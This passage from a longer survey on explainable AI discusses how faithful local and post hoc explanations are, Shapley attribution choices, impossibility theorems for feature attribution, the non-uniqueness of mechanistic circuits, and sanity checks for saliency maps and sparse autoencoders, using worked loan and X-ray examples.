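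A local explanation should therefore state where it holds. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, requires this of any simplified model. He follows Mittelstadt and colleagues, who warn that users must know where an approximation is accurate, where it fails and where its behaviour is uncertain. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, asks that people at least label idealisations as such. He adds that others tend to drop the labels when they repeat the explanation, and readers then mistake the simplified account for the real mechanism.

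An average over all inputs is a poor substitute for such a range. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict people's medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. He measured how well the formula *g* matched the network *f* by

*λ* = 1 − (average of (*f(x)* − *g(x)*)²) ÷ (variance of *f(x)*)

A score of 1 means a perfect match, and a score of 0 means that the formula does no better than always giving the network's average prediction. Here the score was 0.92. He also compared each model with the real costs, on a similar scale:

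| | Fit to the real costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained directly on the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear formula fitted to the network | 0.67 |

The formula shows roughly what the network will predict. Despite its score of 0.92, it cannot help someone who wants to know why the network predicts better than a linear model, because that advantage must come from the part of the network's behaviour that no linear formula can copy.

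The formula's poor fit to the real costs is harder to interpret. If the network had predicted costs as well as the available information allowed, its best linear copy would have been about as good as the linear model trained directly on the costs. The gap between 0.67 and 0.78 therefore suggests that the formula copied some of the network's mistakes, or that the gap is partly due to chance in the test data.

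In a second experiment, on California house prices, Eshbaugh trained the models on the middle 80% of the income range. The match between formula and network was about 0.65 there and in the richest tenth, but only 0.29 in the poorest tenth. Someone who knew only the figure for the middle range would have trusted the formula too much in poor areas. These experiments are small and test explanations of a whole model, so they do not measure how LIME performs near a single input.

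### Whether understanding requires truth

Philosophers call explanation factive if an account has to be true to count as an explanation. The usual argument for this requirement is that without it, discarded theories, like the theory that things burn by releasing a substance called phlogiston, would still count as explanations. The requirement is a problem for post hoc methods, such as those that explain a network with a linear formula, because the formula is not a true account of what the network does.

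Páez, who would give up the requirement that explanations be true for the sake of understanding, describes two ways of relaxing it. Moderate factivists say that only the central claims must be true. The philosopher Catherine Elgin goes further and argues that scientific understanding needs some falsehoods. She calls a model "true enough" when treating the world as if it matched the model does not mislead people. This can be because the model is nearly true, its errors are irrelevant, or it fails only in cases that nobody cares about. Whether a model is true enough can depend on what it is used for.

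The second lender's approximation is true enough for the refused applicant in all three ways. It is nearly right about his score, its error about the squaring is irrelevant to him, and it is badly wrong only for people in very different circumstances. It is not true enough for the journalist in any of these ways.

Páez's example of a subway map shows that a simplified explanation must still get some things right. The map distorts distances and the course of the tunnels, but it must show the right lines, stations and interchanges. Passengers can rely on it to find out where to change trains, but not to plan a walk between two stations.

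The dispute is sharpest over understanding why a particular event happened. In a case Páez takes from Duncan Pritchard, a man believes that vandals burned down his house, but the cause was faulty wiring, so he doesn't understand why it burned down. Páez responds with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is strictly false, but it would be odd to say that the engineer cannot understand the collapse. Páez concludes that understanding why something happened need not depend on truth when it requires theories and idealised models.

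The two cases seem compatible with the stricter view that the answer itself must be true. The engineer would still blame the same overloaded beam if she repeated the calculation with Einstein's physics, but the homeowner would have to withdraw his answer if he learned about the wiring. The bridge case shows only that people can reach a true answer with false tools. Likewise, a refused applicant can accept an approximate formula as long as the factors it names did make the difference to her refusal.

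Páez also believes that a true causal explanation of an opaque model's decision is impossible in principle, because the model contains millions of interdependent values. This is too strong. The number of values makes a complete account unmanageable, but a person can establish a single true claim by changing the input and running the model again. For example, they could show that 3,000 more in income would have changed the outcome.

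He answers that people who only adjust inputs and watch the outputs learn a few poorly supported regularities, and that real what-if reasoning requires some knowledge of how the model works. He therefore prefers a simplified model of the whole system to a separate explanation of each decision. With the second lender, someone who tried a few changes around a debt of 20,000 would conclude that each thousand of debt lowers the score by 4 points. They would have no reason to expect the effect to fall to about 1 point near a debt of 5,000 unless they knew that the lender squares the debt. But an applicant who only needs to know whether paying off 3,000 is enough can do without that knowledge.

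Räz thinks truth and ease of understanding conflict, because every idealisation that makes an explanation easier to understand also makes it less true. He agrees with Rudin that people should choose a readable model when it performs as well as an opaque one, as it often does on data in tables. When it performs worse, he points out that choosing it also loses some truth, because a less accurate model captures less of the world. A doctor using a readable but less accurate model would know exactly how it reached each diagnosis, but more of those diagnoses would be wrong.

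### Learning about the world from an opaque model

The discussion so far has been about understanding the model itself, but scientists often want to understand the thing it predicts. A bank's auditor may ask how a model predicts which borrowers will default, while an economist may ask why people default and hope to learn the answer from the model.

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Sullivan argues that an economist is limited mainly by a lack of evidence connecting the model to the world, which she calls link uncertainty, rather than by the model's opacity. She begins with a transparent model by the economist Thomas Schelling, who placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard to represent two groups of residents. He moved a coin to the nearest empty square whenever more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. After enough moves, the board was segregated,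 even though the rule let a coin stay where only 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind.

Schelling's board gives a *how-possibly* explanation, which shows one way segregation could arise. A *how-actually* explanation would show what caused it in real cities. Nobody could find that out by studying the board more closely or reading the code of a computer version. It required research on real people's preferences, which came many years later and gave limited support to the idea that such preferences are one of the causes.

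Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- The first recognises skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know a great deal about how the appearance of a mole relates to cancer, so the link is strong, at least for the mostly white skin in the training images.
- The second, called Deep Patient, predicts dozens of diseases from medical records. It did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so that having had a test reveals little. This suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, which are not causes of disease.
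- The third guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five pictures of each person, it could tell a gay man from a straight one with a score of 91%, and the figure for women was 83%. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with hormones in the womb.

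Opacity is roughly the same in all three cases, so it cannot explain why the first teaches us more about its subject than the third. This is a good argument that the link matters, but it does not show that opacity is harmless, because people could object to the hormone theory in this way only after they had found out that the network used grooming. Sullivan accepts that scientists need some idea of what a model relies on, and mentions heat maps showing that a network told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Her critics add that her claim holds for a weak kind of understanding, such as grasping that certain things go together, but not for understanding why they do.

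She has since given opacity a larger role. *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* argues that scientists need both stronger outside evidence and a more transparent model when a mistaken conclusion would do more harm. Her comparison with Schelling's board is also under discussion. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without describing what produces it.

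### Why a faithful explanation of an accurate model is not enough

It is tempting to think that a good enough model and a good enough explanation would together reveal how the world works. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that they would not, even if both were perfect. They describe a chain with two links:

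*f* ← *h* ← *g*

Here *f* is the phenomenon (for instance, how a disease changes the lungs), *h* is a model trained to predict it, and *g* is an explanation of the model. Each arrow points from an approximation to what it approximates. Scientists establish that *h* is reliable by comparing its predictions with the outcomes that *f* produces. They establish that *g* is faithful by comparing it with *h*. Neither step compares the workings of *h* with those of *f*.

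The two loan programs that reach the same results by different steps show how the chain can fail even when both checks succeed. Suppose *f* works like the program that subtracts the debt and the penalty one at a time, and *h* works like the one that adds them together first. A perfectly faithful *g* then describes *h* as calculating a total of debt and penalty. A scientist who inferred that *f* also calculates this total would be wrong, and a more detailed explanation would not help her, because the added detail would also be about *h*.

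One reply is to build knowledge of the phenomenon into the model, for example by allowing only models whose parts correspond to known causes. Oh and Jin agree that a faithful explanation of such a model can describe the world. But the correspondence comes from the scientists' assumptions, and nothing makes the model match the phenomenon in more detail than the scientists specified.

They conclude that the chain cannot support how-actually claims by itself. They argue that reliability and faithfulness cannot justify a belief about the structure of *f*, because a scientist could have both and still be wrong. This standard seems too strict, since nearly all scientific evidence makes conclusions likely without guaranteeing them. Their conclusion needs only the weaker claim that when two possible structures would produce the same outcomes, reliability and faithfulness give no reason to prefer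 one to the other. That reason has to come from elsewhere, such as an established theory or an experiment on the phenomenon.

They also hold that even a how-possibly claim needs outside support before it should count as a candidate hypothesis. This seems right if it means that scientists need some reason to spend time and money testing one feature of a model rather than another. It would be too strict as a rule about where hypotheses may come from, since a guess can be right whatever prompted it.

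### A case from chest X-rays

Oh and Jin apply their argument to networks that DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined in 2021. The networks detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays and did well on images held back from training. Heat maps highlighted cloudy areas in the lungs, which are a plausible sign of disease. The maps also highlighted the edges of the images, the outline of the heart, and the markers that show the patient's left or right side.

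Each highlighted feature suggests a hypothesis about how infected patients' images differ from others. To check whether the networks used the markers, the researchers exchanged the markers of a positive and a negative image. This changed the output far more than exchanging random patches of the same size, so the heat maps were faithful on this point. But the positive and negative images came from different sources, which used different markers, so a marker was a sign of the image's source, not of the disease. On images from new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The heat maps didn't distinguish the markers from the cloudy lungs, and the researchers could tell them apart only because they knew how the images had been collected and what radiologists look for.

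The position of the patient's body is harder to rule out. Part of it was related to the diagnosis in the same way in both of the study's datasets, so a network could rely on it and still pass a test on new hospitals. Oh and Jin consider what would happen if this were true of every hospital researchers could reach. A network that recognised disease and one that recognised posture would then make the same predictions at all of them, so more tests of this kind could not tell the two networks apart.

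The two networks would give different results for a sick patient who was positioned like a healthy one. If no such patient turns up, researchers could alter an image to show signs of disease without changing the posture, or look for a ward that positions every patient the same way. Both tests require knowledge about the disease or the hospital that neither the network nor its explanation can supply. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that a network has found a sign of disease in these images, rather than of posture, remains a hypothesis.

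The same question arises for a 2026 paper by Klein and colleagues, which Oh and Jin list among recent uses of post hoc explanation. Its title says that an analysis of pancreas sections with explainable AI "identifies traits of type 2 diabetes". A faithful explanation can show which traits a model uses to recognise tissue from people with diabetes. But researchers need evidence about pancreases to determine whether those traits belong to the disease or to something that merely accompanies it in the donors or in the preparation of the samples.

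## What mathematical results show about faithfulness

Two correct calculations may disagree about how much an input contributed to a model's output, even when anyone can read the model. Mathematical results help to distinguish these disagreements, which arise because the question was incomplete, from wrong explanations.

### Two correct ways to divide the credit

Take a third invented lender, which approves homeowners and refuses everyone else. It also records whether each applicant has home insurance, but makes no use of the answer. Its model is

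*f(x₁, x₂)* = *x₁*

where *x₁* is 1 for a homeowner and 0 for anyone else, *x₂* is 1 for a person with home insurance and 0 for anyone else, and an output of 1 means approval. In the lender's records, half of the applicants own a home. All the homeowners have insurance, and nobody else does. An insured homeowner applies and gets the loan.

A common way to divide the credit for her approval between the two inputs is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing a group's winnings among its members. The members join the group one at a time, and each receives the amount by which the winnings rise on joining. A member's final share is the average over every possible order:

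share of *i* = average over all orders of [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *S* is the set of members who joined before *i*, and *v*(*S*) is what those members win on their own. To explain a model, researchers treat the inputs as the members and let *v*(*S*) be the output they would expect if they knew only the inputs in *S*.

Someone who knows nothing about the applicant expects an output of 0.5, because the lender approves half of all applicants. Someone who knows that she owns a home expects 1, and so does someone who knows both facts. It is less clear what to expect from her insurance alone. One answer breaks the correlation between the inputs: set the insurance to "yes" and draw home ownership at random from all applicants, which gives 0.5. The other keeps the correlation: look only at applicants with insurance, all of whom own a home, which gives 1. The credits then come out as follows:

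| Order in which the facts become known | Breaking the correlation: home, insurance | Keeping the correlation: home, insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Home first | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| Insurance first | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |

Both pairs add up to 0.5, the difference between her output and the average output.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, call the values that break the correlation "interventional" and those that keep it "observational". They argue that neither is right in general. Interventional values are "true to the model" because they give no credit to an input that the model ignores. Observational values are "true to the data" because they spread credit over inputs that carry the same information. If the typical applicant's figures are the averages, the 16 points that the first lender's applicant lost for her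 income are an interventional value. In a linear model, this value is the input's weight times its distance from the average, which here is 2 × (32 − 40) = −16.

Interventional values have a drawback too. To calculate them, researchers must run the model on cases that never occur, such as a homeowner without insurance. The training data contain no such cases, so the model's outputs for them may be arbitrary.

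Chen and colleagues tested both versions on a model that predicts which borrowers will default. They ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them in that order with average values, and measured how fast the predicted risk fell. The risk was almost certain to fall faster with the interventional ranking, as it did, because for their type of model an interventional value measures the effect of replacing an input with its average.

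Their second, more informative test used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a linear model that uses as few genes as it can, so it tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and may pick the wrong one. Observational values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did, because they also gave credit to genes correlated with the chosen one. But interventional values improved too when the researchers switched to a model that spreads weight over correlated genes. Training that model took seconds, while preparing the observational values took six hours. A scientist who wants to learn about genes may therefore do better to switch models than to switch to observational values.

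*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds an option that accounts for how the inputs affect one another. Giving a tenant home insurance would not make her a homeowner, so this approach again gives credits of 0.5 and 0. If the two inputs influenced each other, the result would match the observational values. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the choice as a source of controversy.

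The two sets of numbers would conflict only if both were meant to measure how much the insurance counts in the lender's calculation. It counts for zero, because the lender never uses it. The 0.25 correctly reflects that knowing about her insurance would help someone guess the outcome. An auditor may want that kind of information, for instance to find out whether a model that ignores race still favours one racial group through other inputs. But telling an applicant refused by such a model that the lender had used her race would repeat the mistake that Rudin found in ProPublica's account of COMPAS.

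### Why an attribution may not reveal the effect of a change

Choosing the interventional version does not make an attribution a reliable guide to what would happen if an input changed. Suppose that a lender's score depends only on income, in thousands, and that the explanation compares each applicant with someone who has no income. The lender might be using either of these models:

| Income | Score from model A | Score from model B |
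|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 32 | 52 | 48 |

Model A adds one point for each thousand of income. Model B adds two points for each thousand up to 20,000 and subtracts one for each thousand above that. An applicant who earns 30,000 scores 50 under either model, which is 30 more than someone with no income, so her income gets an attribution of +30 in both cases. If she earned 2,000 more, her score would rise under model A and fall under model B, but she can't tell from the +30 which would happen.

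Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem affects every attribution method with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over a set of comparison cases, called the baseline.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

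SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two widely used methods, have both properties. SHAP is based on Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients adds up a model's sensitivity to an input along a path from the baseline. Observational Shapley values are not linear in this sense, so the theorem does not cover them. They give the homeowner's insurance a credit of 0.25, while a linear method would give it none because it adds nothing to the lender's output.

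The theorem also assumes that the input in question varies continuously around the case, and that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the person is asking about. The class of possible models must include models that behave in any chosen way within that range and follow simple straight-line patterns outside it. Moderately large neural networks meet this condition.

Now suppose someone uses the attributions to test whether the score falls as income rises. The test's sensitivity is its chance of reporting a fall when there is one, and its specificity is its chance of not reporting a fall when the score rises. If both figures must hold for every model in the class, then

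specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss scores 0.5 on each, so no test based on these attributions can guarantee a better balance than guessing. The proof, like the table above, keeps the model's behaviour near the case fixed and changes it further away until the attribution reaches any chosen value. That value can be zero, so an attribution of zero does not show that an input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain entry requirements had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment.

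The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not settle whether attributions usually work for models that people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five sets of tabular data and three sets of images. They tested whether attributions could show which direction of change in an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost every test. Simpler methods that examine only small changes to the example being explained sometimes did much better on tables, but no method clearly beat chance on images. The networks were small but were not built to make the methods fail, so the problem is not limited to contrived examples.

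Despite the theorem, people can learn how a model behaves. Attributions are informative about linear models, and the slope of the output at a given case shows the effect of small enough changes. More simply, the applicant in the example can ask the lender to run the model with an income of 32,000.

Testing whether any change within a range would affect a model's output requires many runs and a limit on how steeply the output can change. Without that limit, the output could spike between the tested values. In Bilodeau and colleagues' example of ten pixels in an X-ray watermark, about 20,000 runs with such a limit would detect an effect of more than 1% with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this is practical only for narrow questions. Bilodeau and colleagues' main advice is to define the task first and then choose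 a method that addresses it directly.

### What a faithfulness score measures

Shanklin and colleagues prove that three published measures of faithfulness can rank explanations in opposite orders. They construct a model with four inputs, A to D, that gives a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing A alone lowers the score by 12, and removing B, C or D alone lowers it by 3, 2 or 1. They compare three explanations of this model, each of which gives every input a credit. *Infidelity* is the average squared error when the credits are used to predict these losses. *Sufficiency* is the loss when only the two inputs with the most credit remain, and *comprehensiveness* is the loss when those two inputs are removed. Lower values are better for infidelity and sufficiency, and higher values are better for comprehensiveness.

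| Credit to A, B, C, D | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation scores best on one of the three measures. The one that perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single input scores worst on the other two, because the inputs interact when more than one is missing.

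To make such differences visible, Shanklin and colleagues write each measure as a "faithfulness functional", a formula with three components:

- The *comparisons* are the altered inputs on which to run the model.
- The *assessment rule* states which response from the model would support the explanation.
- The *aggregation rule* combines the results into one number, for instance by averaging them.

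Infidelity compares the full input with versions that each lack one feature, penalises the explanation's wrong predictions and averages the penalties. Sufficiency makes a single comparison and rewards a score that stays high. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published measures in this way and conclude that all of them test the explanation against the model's actual outputs but differ in what they take the explanation to mean. Comprehensiveness tests whether the output depends on the chosen features, and sufficiency tests whether those features are enough to produce it. These tests correspond to the two readings of "income counted most".

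This conclusion is partly built into the framework, which admits only measures that compare the model's outputs on original and altered inputs. The framework does not cover whether an explanation matches the model's internal steps. Within that scope, though, the table shows that the choice of measure may determine which explanation method scores best.

Shanklin and colleagues therefore argue that people must justify their choice of measure by the question the explanation answers, the rules that apply to it and the purposes it serves. They test this on a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for telling applicants the main reasons they were refused. The procedure lists the factors with the largest Shapley values relative to an approved applicant.

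Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3, and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice listing the two largest contributions would name the late payments and the recent applications. Yet correcting either omitted factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named one. If the applicant's credit use had been recorded incorrectly, the notice would give her no reason to check that record.

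Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone is not always better. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so both are scored as having no effect. The notice must explain why the applicant was refused rather than approved. That purpose supports some choices, such as comparing her with someone who only just qualified, but it does not settle how to divide joint effects between factors.

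### Many mechanisms for one small network

Mechanistic interpretability seems to avoid this ambiguity, because its explanations are claims that a network carries out particular steps in particular places. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined whether only one such explanation passes the usual tests. They used networks small enough to check nearly every candidate.

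Their main example is a network that computes "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three units each. Several algorithms compute this function through different intermediate steps. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the two are not both 1. Another checks whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

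The researchers first looked for circuits by removing parts of the network and testing whether the rest still gave the right answers. They found 85 circuits that worked perfectly. They then looked for ways to describe each unit in a circuit as a logical step and found an average of about 536 consistent descriptions per circuit.

A simplified case shows how two descriptions of one unit can both fit the measurements. Suppose the unit's activity is 0 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on and 1 when both are on. A researcher who treats any activity above 0.25 as "yes" will say that the unit computes "or", while one who sets the threshold at 0.75 will say that it computes "and".

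Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers increased the size of each hidden layer from two to five units, the median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they counted only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

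The 85 circuits that each reproduce the behaviour contradict one another only if each is said to be the one that the intact network uses, and a test that removes everything else cannot establish this. The different descriptions of a single circuit are more troubling, because the same unit cannot be both an "or" step and an "and" step in one algorithm. However, exclusive or has only four input combinations, and a task with more varied inputs might rule out more descriptions. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may differ from their small networks, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear must show why it would.

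Méloux and colleagues do not conclude that every explanation must be unique. On the pragmatic view, several explanations may serve equally well for predicting or controlling a network, but current tests are too permissive to establish which algorithm it runs. Preferring the simplest explanation would help, but they doubt that one extra unit is enough reason to reject an entirely different account, and in their experiments simplicity did not single out one explanation. They recommend stricter causal tests and several kinds of evidence.

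### Matching a network to an algorithm

The stricter tests they mean come from the theory of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if researchers can match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network so that intervening on a variable and intervening on its matching part have corresponding effects.

Suppose a researcher matches one unit to the step "at least one input is on". She runs the network with both inputs off and records the unit's activity. Then she runs it with one input on, but replaces the unit's activity with the recorded value. In the algorithm, the same swap changes the step from "yes" to "no" and the output from 1 to 0. If the network's output also changes to 0, the match passes this test. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

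Méloux and colleagues also used this score. They tested just two algorithms by hand on their exclusive-or network and found 159 different perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. They note that the score is weaker than full causal abstraction, which also requires researchers to account for every part they leave out.

The meaning of a successful swap test also depends on what counts as a match. Suppose an early layer only copies the two inputs, and later layers work out whether they differ. A researcher could label the early layer's activity patterns (0, 1) and (1, 0) as "different" and the patterns (0, 0) and (1, 1) as "same", then report that this layer has already compared the inputs. Her swaps would succeed, because replacing a "same" pattern with a "different" one changes the final output as expected. But she made the comparison herself when she labelled the patterns.

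*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any neural network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if researchers may use mappings of any complexity. One condition is that different inputs always produce different activity in every layer. No information is then lost, so a sufficiently complicated mapping can extract whatever the algorithm needs. In the experiments, learned mappings achieved nearly perfect scores even on untrained networks with random weights. The mappings also worked on new test cases, so such tests do not expose the problem.

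The natural reply is to restrict the mappings. If there is reason to think that a network stores a concept as a direction in its activity, researchers can allow only linear mappings, which use weighted sums. This would rule out the false discovery in the copying layer, because no single cutoff on a weighted sum of two inputs can separate (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). Without such a reason, the paper recommends weighing a mapping's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers can also test the same mapping method on an untrained network, where a high score suggests that the result comes from the mapping rather than from anything the network learned.

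Restricting the mappings does not remove every ambiguity. The loan program subtracts an applicant's debt and then her penalty, without ever storing their total. A linear mapping can still add the two and treat the sum as a variable, and swapping in a new total would then have the right effect on the score. This match shows that the score depends on the debt and the penalty only through their total, but it would be wrong to infer that the program calculates that total.

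### What depends on purpose and what does not

The purpose of an explanation determines which claim it should make, but not whether that claim is true. A simulation in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) can illustrate the difference. Suppose someone labels a unit in an image network "blue feather". In the simulation's figures for a rare concept, scaled to 10,000 images, 10 images show the concept, and the unit is active for 500 images, only 9 of which show it.

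The label's accuracy is 95%, because the unit is inactive for nearly all the images without a blue feather. The unit also responds to 9 of the 10 blue feathers, but fewer than 2% of the images that activate it contain one. Given the same numbers, a researcher who wants to find every blue feather might be satisfied with the label, while one who wants to know what the unit usually responds to should reject it.

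Once researchers have chosen a measure, a list of possible labels and a source of images, they can also calculate how far to trust the result. For accuracy, the bound that Yan and colleagues prove is

error ≤ √(ln(2*k* ÷ *δ*) ÷ 2*n*)

where *k* is the number of labels, *n* the number of randomly chosen images and *δ* the accepted chance that the bound fails. With 1,000 labels, 10,000 images and a 5% chance of failure, every label's measured accuracy is within about 2.3 percentage points of its true value. This guarantees the measurement, not the choice of accuracy as the measure.

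Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply the same division to whole mechanisms. The user chooses how to measure the mismatch between explanation and model, which inputs matter and how much error is acceptable. After the user makes these choices, whether an explanation stays within the error limit is a fact about the model. Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest explanation that stays within it.

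Several explanations may remain even after the user has made these choices. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call such a group an equivalence class, meaning that researchers cannot tell its members apart with the interactions available to them. They compare it to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. A new kind of intervention may likewise separate two accounts of a network that have passed every earlier test. Until then, researchers can assert only what the remaining accounts have in common.

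These results affect the choice between readable models and explanations added afterwards in different ways. The lender's rule *f(x₁, x₂)* = *x₁* is itself the algorithm, so nobody has to search for a hidden one, and the problems of matching and identifiability do not arise. There are still two Shapley answers for this rule, but anyone who can read it can see that the insurance plays no part. Someone who receives only the credits of 0.25 and 0.25 cannot see this and needs to know what the credits measure.

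## Tests of explanations against the model's own computation

Researchers can test an explanation by changing the network and checking whether the explanation changes too, or by switching off the parts of the network the explanation leaves out. With a language model, they can also compare what the model writes about how it works with what they find inside the model.

### Heat maps for networks with scrambled weights

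If a researcher replaces a network's weights with random numbers, an explanation of what the network learned should change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this on heat maps for image networks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomised one layer after another, starting from the output, and compared each new map with the original.

They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until the networks matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorised arbitrary labels and can only guess on new images. If its heat maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps can't explain how images relate to labels.

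The simplest maps, which show how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, changed a lot in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the output back through the network, produced the same maps however many layers the researchers randomised. These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines in a picture without using a trained network.

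For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several layers. But the signs of the pixels' scores, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the label, stopped matching the original almost at once. The method multiplies each pixel's effect by the difference between that pixel and a baseline, usually black. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel therefore gets zero whatever the model's weights are, so the digit's shape in the map comes from the picture itself.

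Passing the test proves little, because a method that coloured pixels at random, using the weights to seed its random number generator, would produce a new map whenever the weights changed. Failing is more informative, but the result can depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version, producing maps that highlighted the relevant object and looked different from those for a random network. The 2018 result therefore shows that the method ignored the weights on the images tested, which is reason enough to distrust it on those images, but it doesn't show that the method always ignores the weights.

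### Readable features in networks that have learned nothing

When Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same check to sparse autoencoders, the scores for automated descriptions of features did not distinguish trained models from random ones. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. A second language model then described each feature. To score a description, the researchers gave it to a language model with new examples in which they had marked certain words, and asked which examples had marks on the words that activated the feature.

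Features from the random copies often scored about as well as those from the trained models. The gap was wider for the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding that such scores can distinguish trained from random one-layer networks.

A control experiment suggests that the descriptions matched real features. When the researchers gave every word a new random code each time it appeared, the scores fell to about the level of guessing. In a network with random weights but consistent codes, each word still produces its own recognisable pattern of activity. A feature that responds to one word therefore exists in that network, and a description that names the word is correct, even though it doesn't describe anything the network learned.

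Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while in random networks they still responded to only one or a few. The researchers therefore leave open the possibility that autoencoders find something of interest in trained models, but they argue that a high average score is not evidence of it.

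A year later, researchers randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which stores the pattern that each feature contributes when the autoencoder rebuilds the network's activity. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed one of these at random values, or let the decoder's patterns move only a limited distance from a random start. They then trained the rest as usual on activity from real language models:

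| | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the network's activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of the features' descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Match between single features and known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Precise edits to the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most surprising, because editing a model is an intervention and should be a stricter test than describing it. But the result is stronger evidence against the scores than against autoencoders, because the half that the researchers left free could learn a good deal, and the limited version let each pattern turn by up to 37 degrees.

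In another experiment, a more direct test of autoencoders, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activity from 3,200 known features. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were active far more often than others. All four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in this activity, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders mostly recovered the features that were active most often, because those account for most of the variation. The artificial data had exactly the structure that autoencoders assume. Nobody knows whether the activity of real networks has it, so there is little reason to expect better results there.

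### A statistical remedy

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for chance matches.

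The paper argues that interpretability needs the same discipline, and proposes that researchers run their whole method on many randomised copies of a network as well as on the trained one. They can then calculate

*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) ÷ (1 + number of random copies)

If 3 of 100 random copies match or beat the trained network, *p* is 4 ÷ 101, or about 0.04. If trained and random networks did not really differ, *p* would be 0.05 or less at most one time in twenty. Twenty copies are enough to reach that threshold if none of them matches or beats the trained network.

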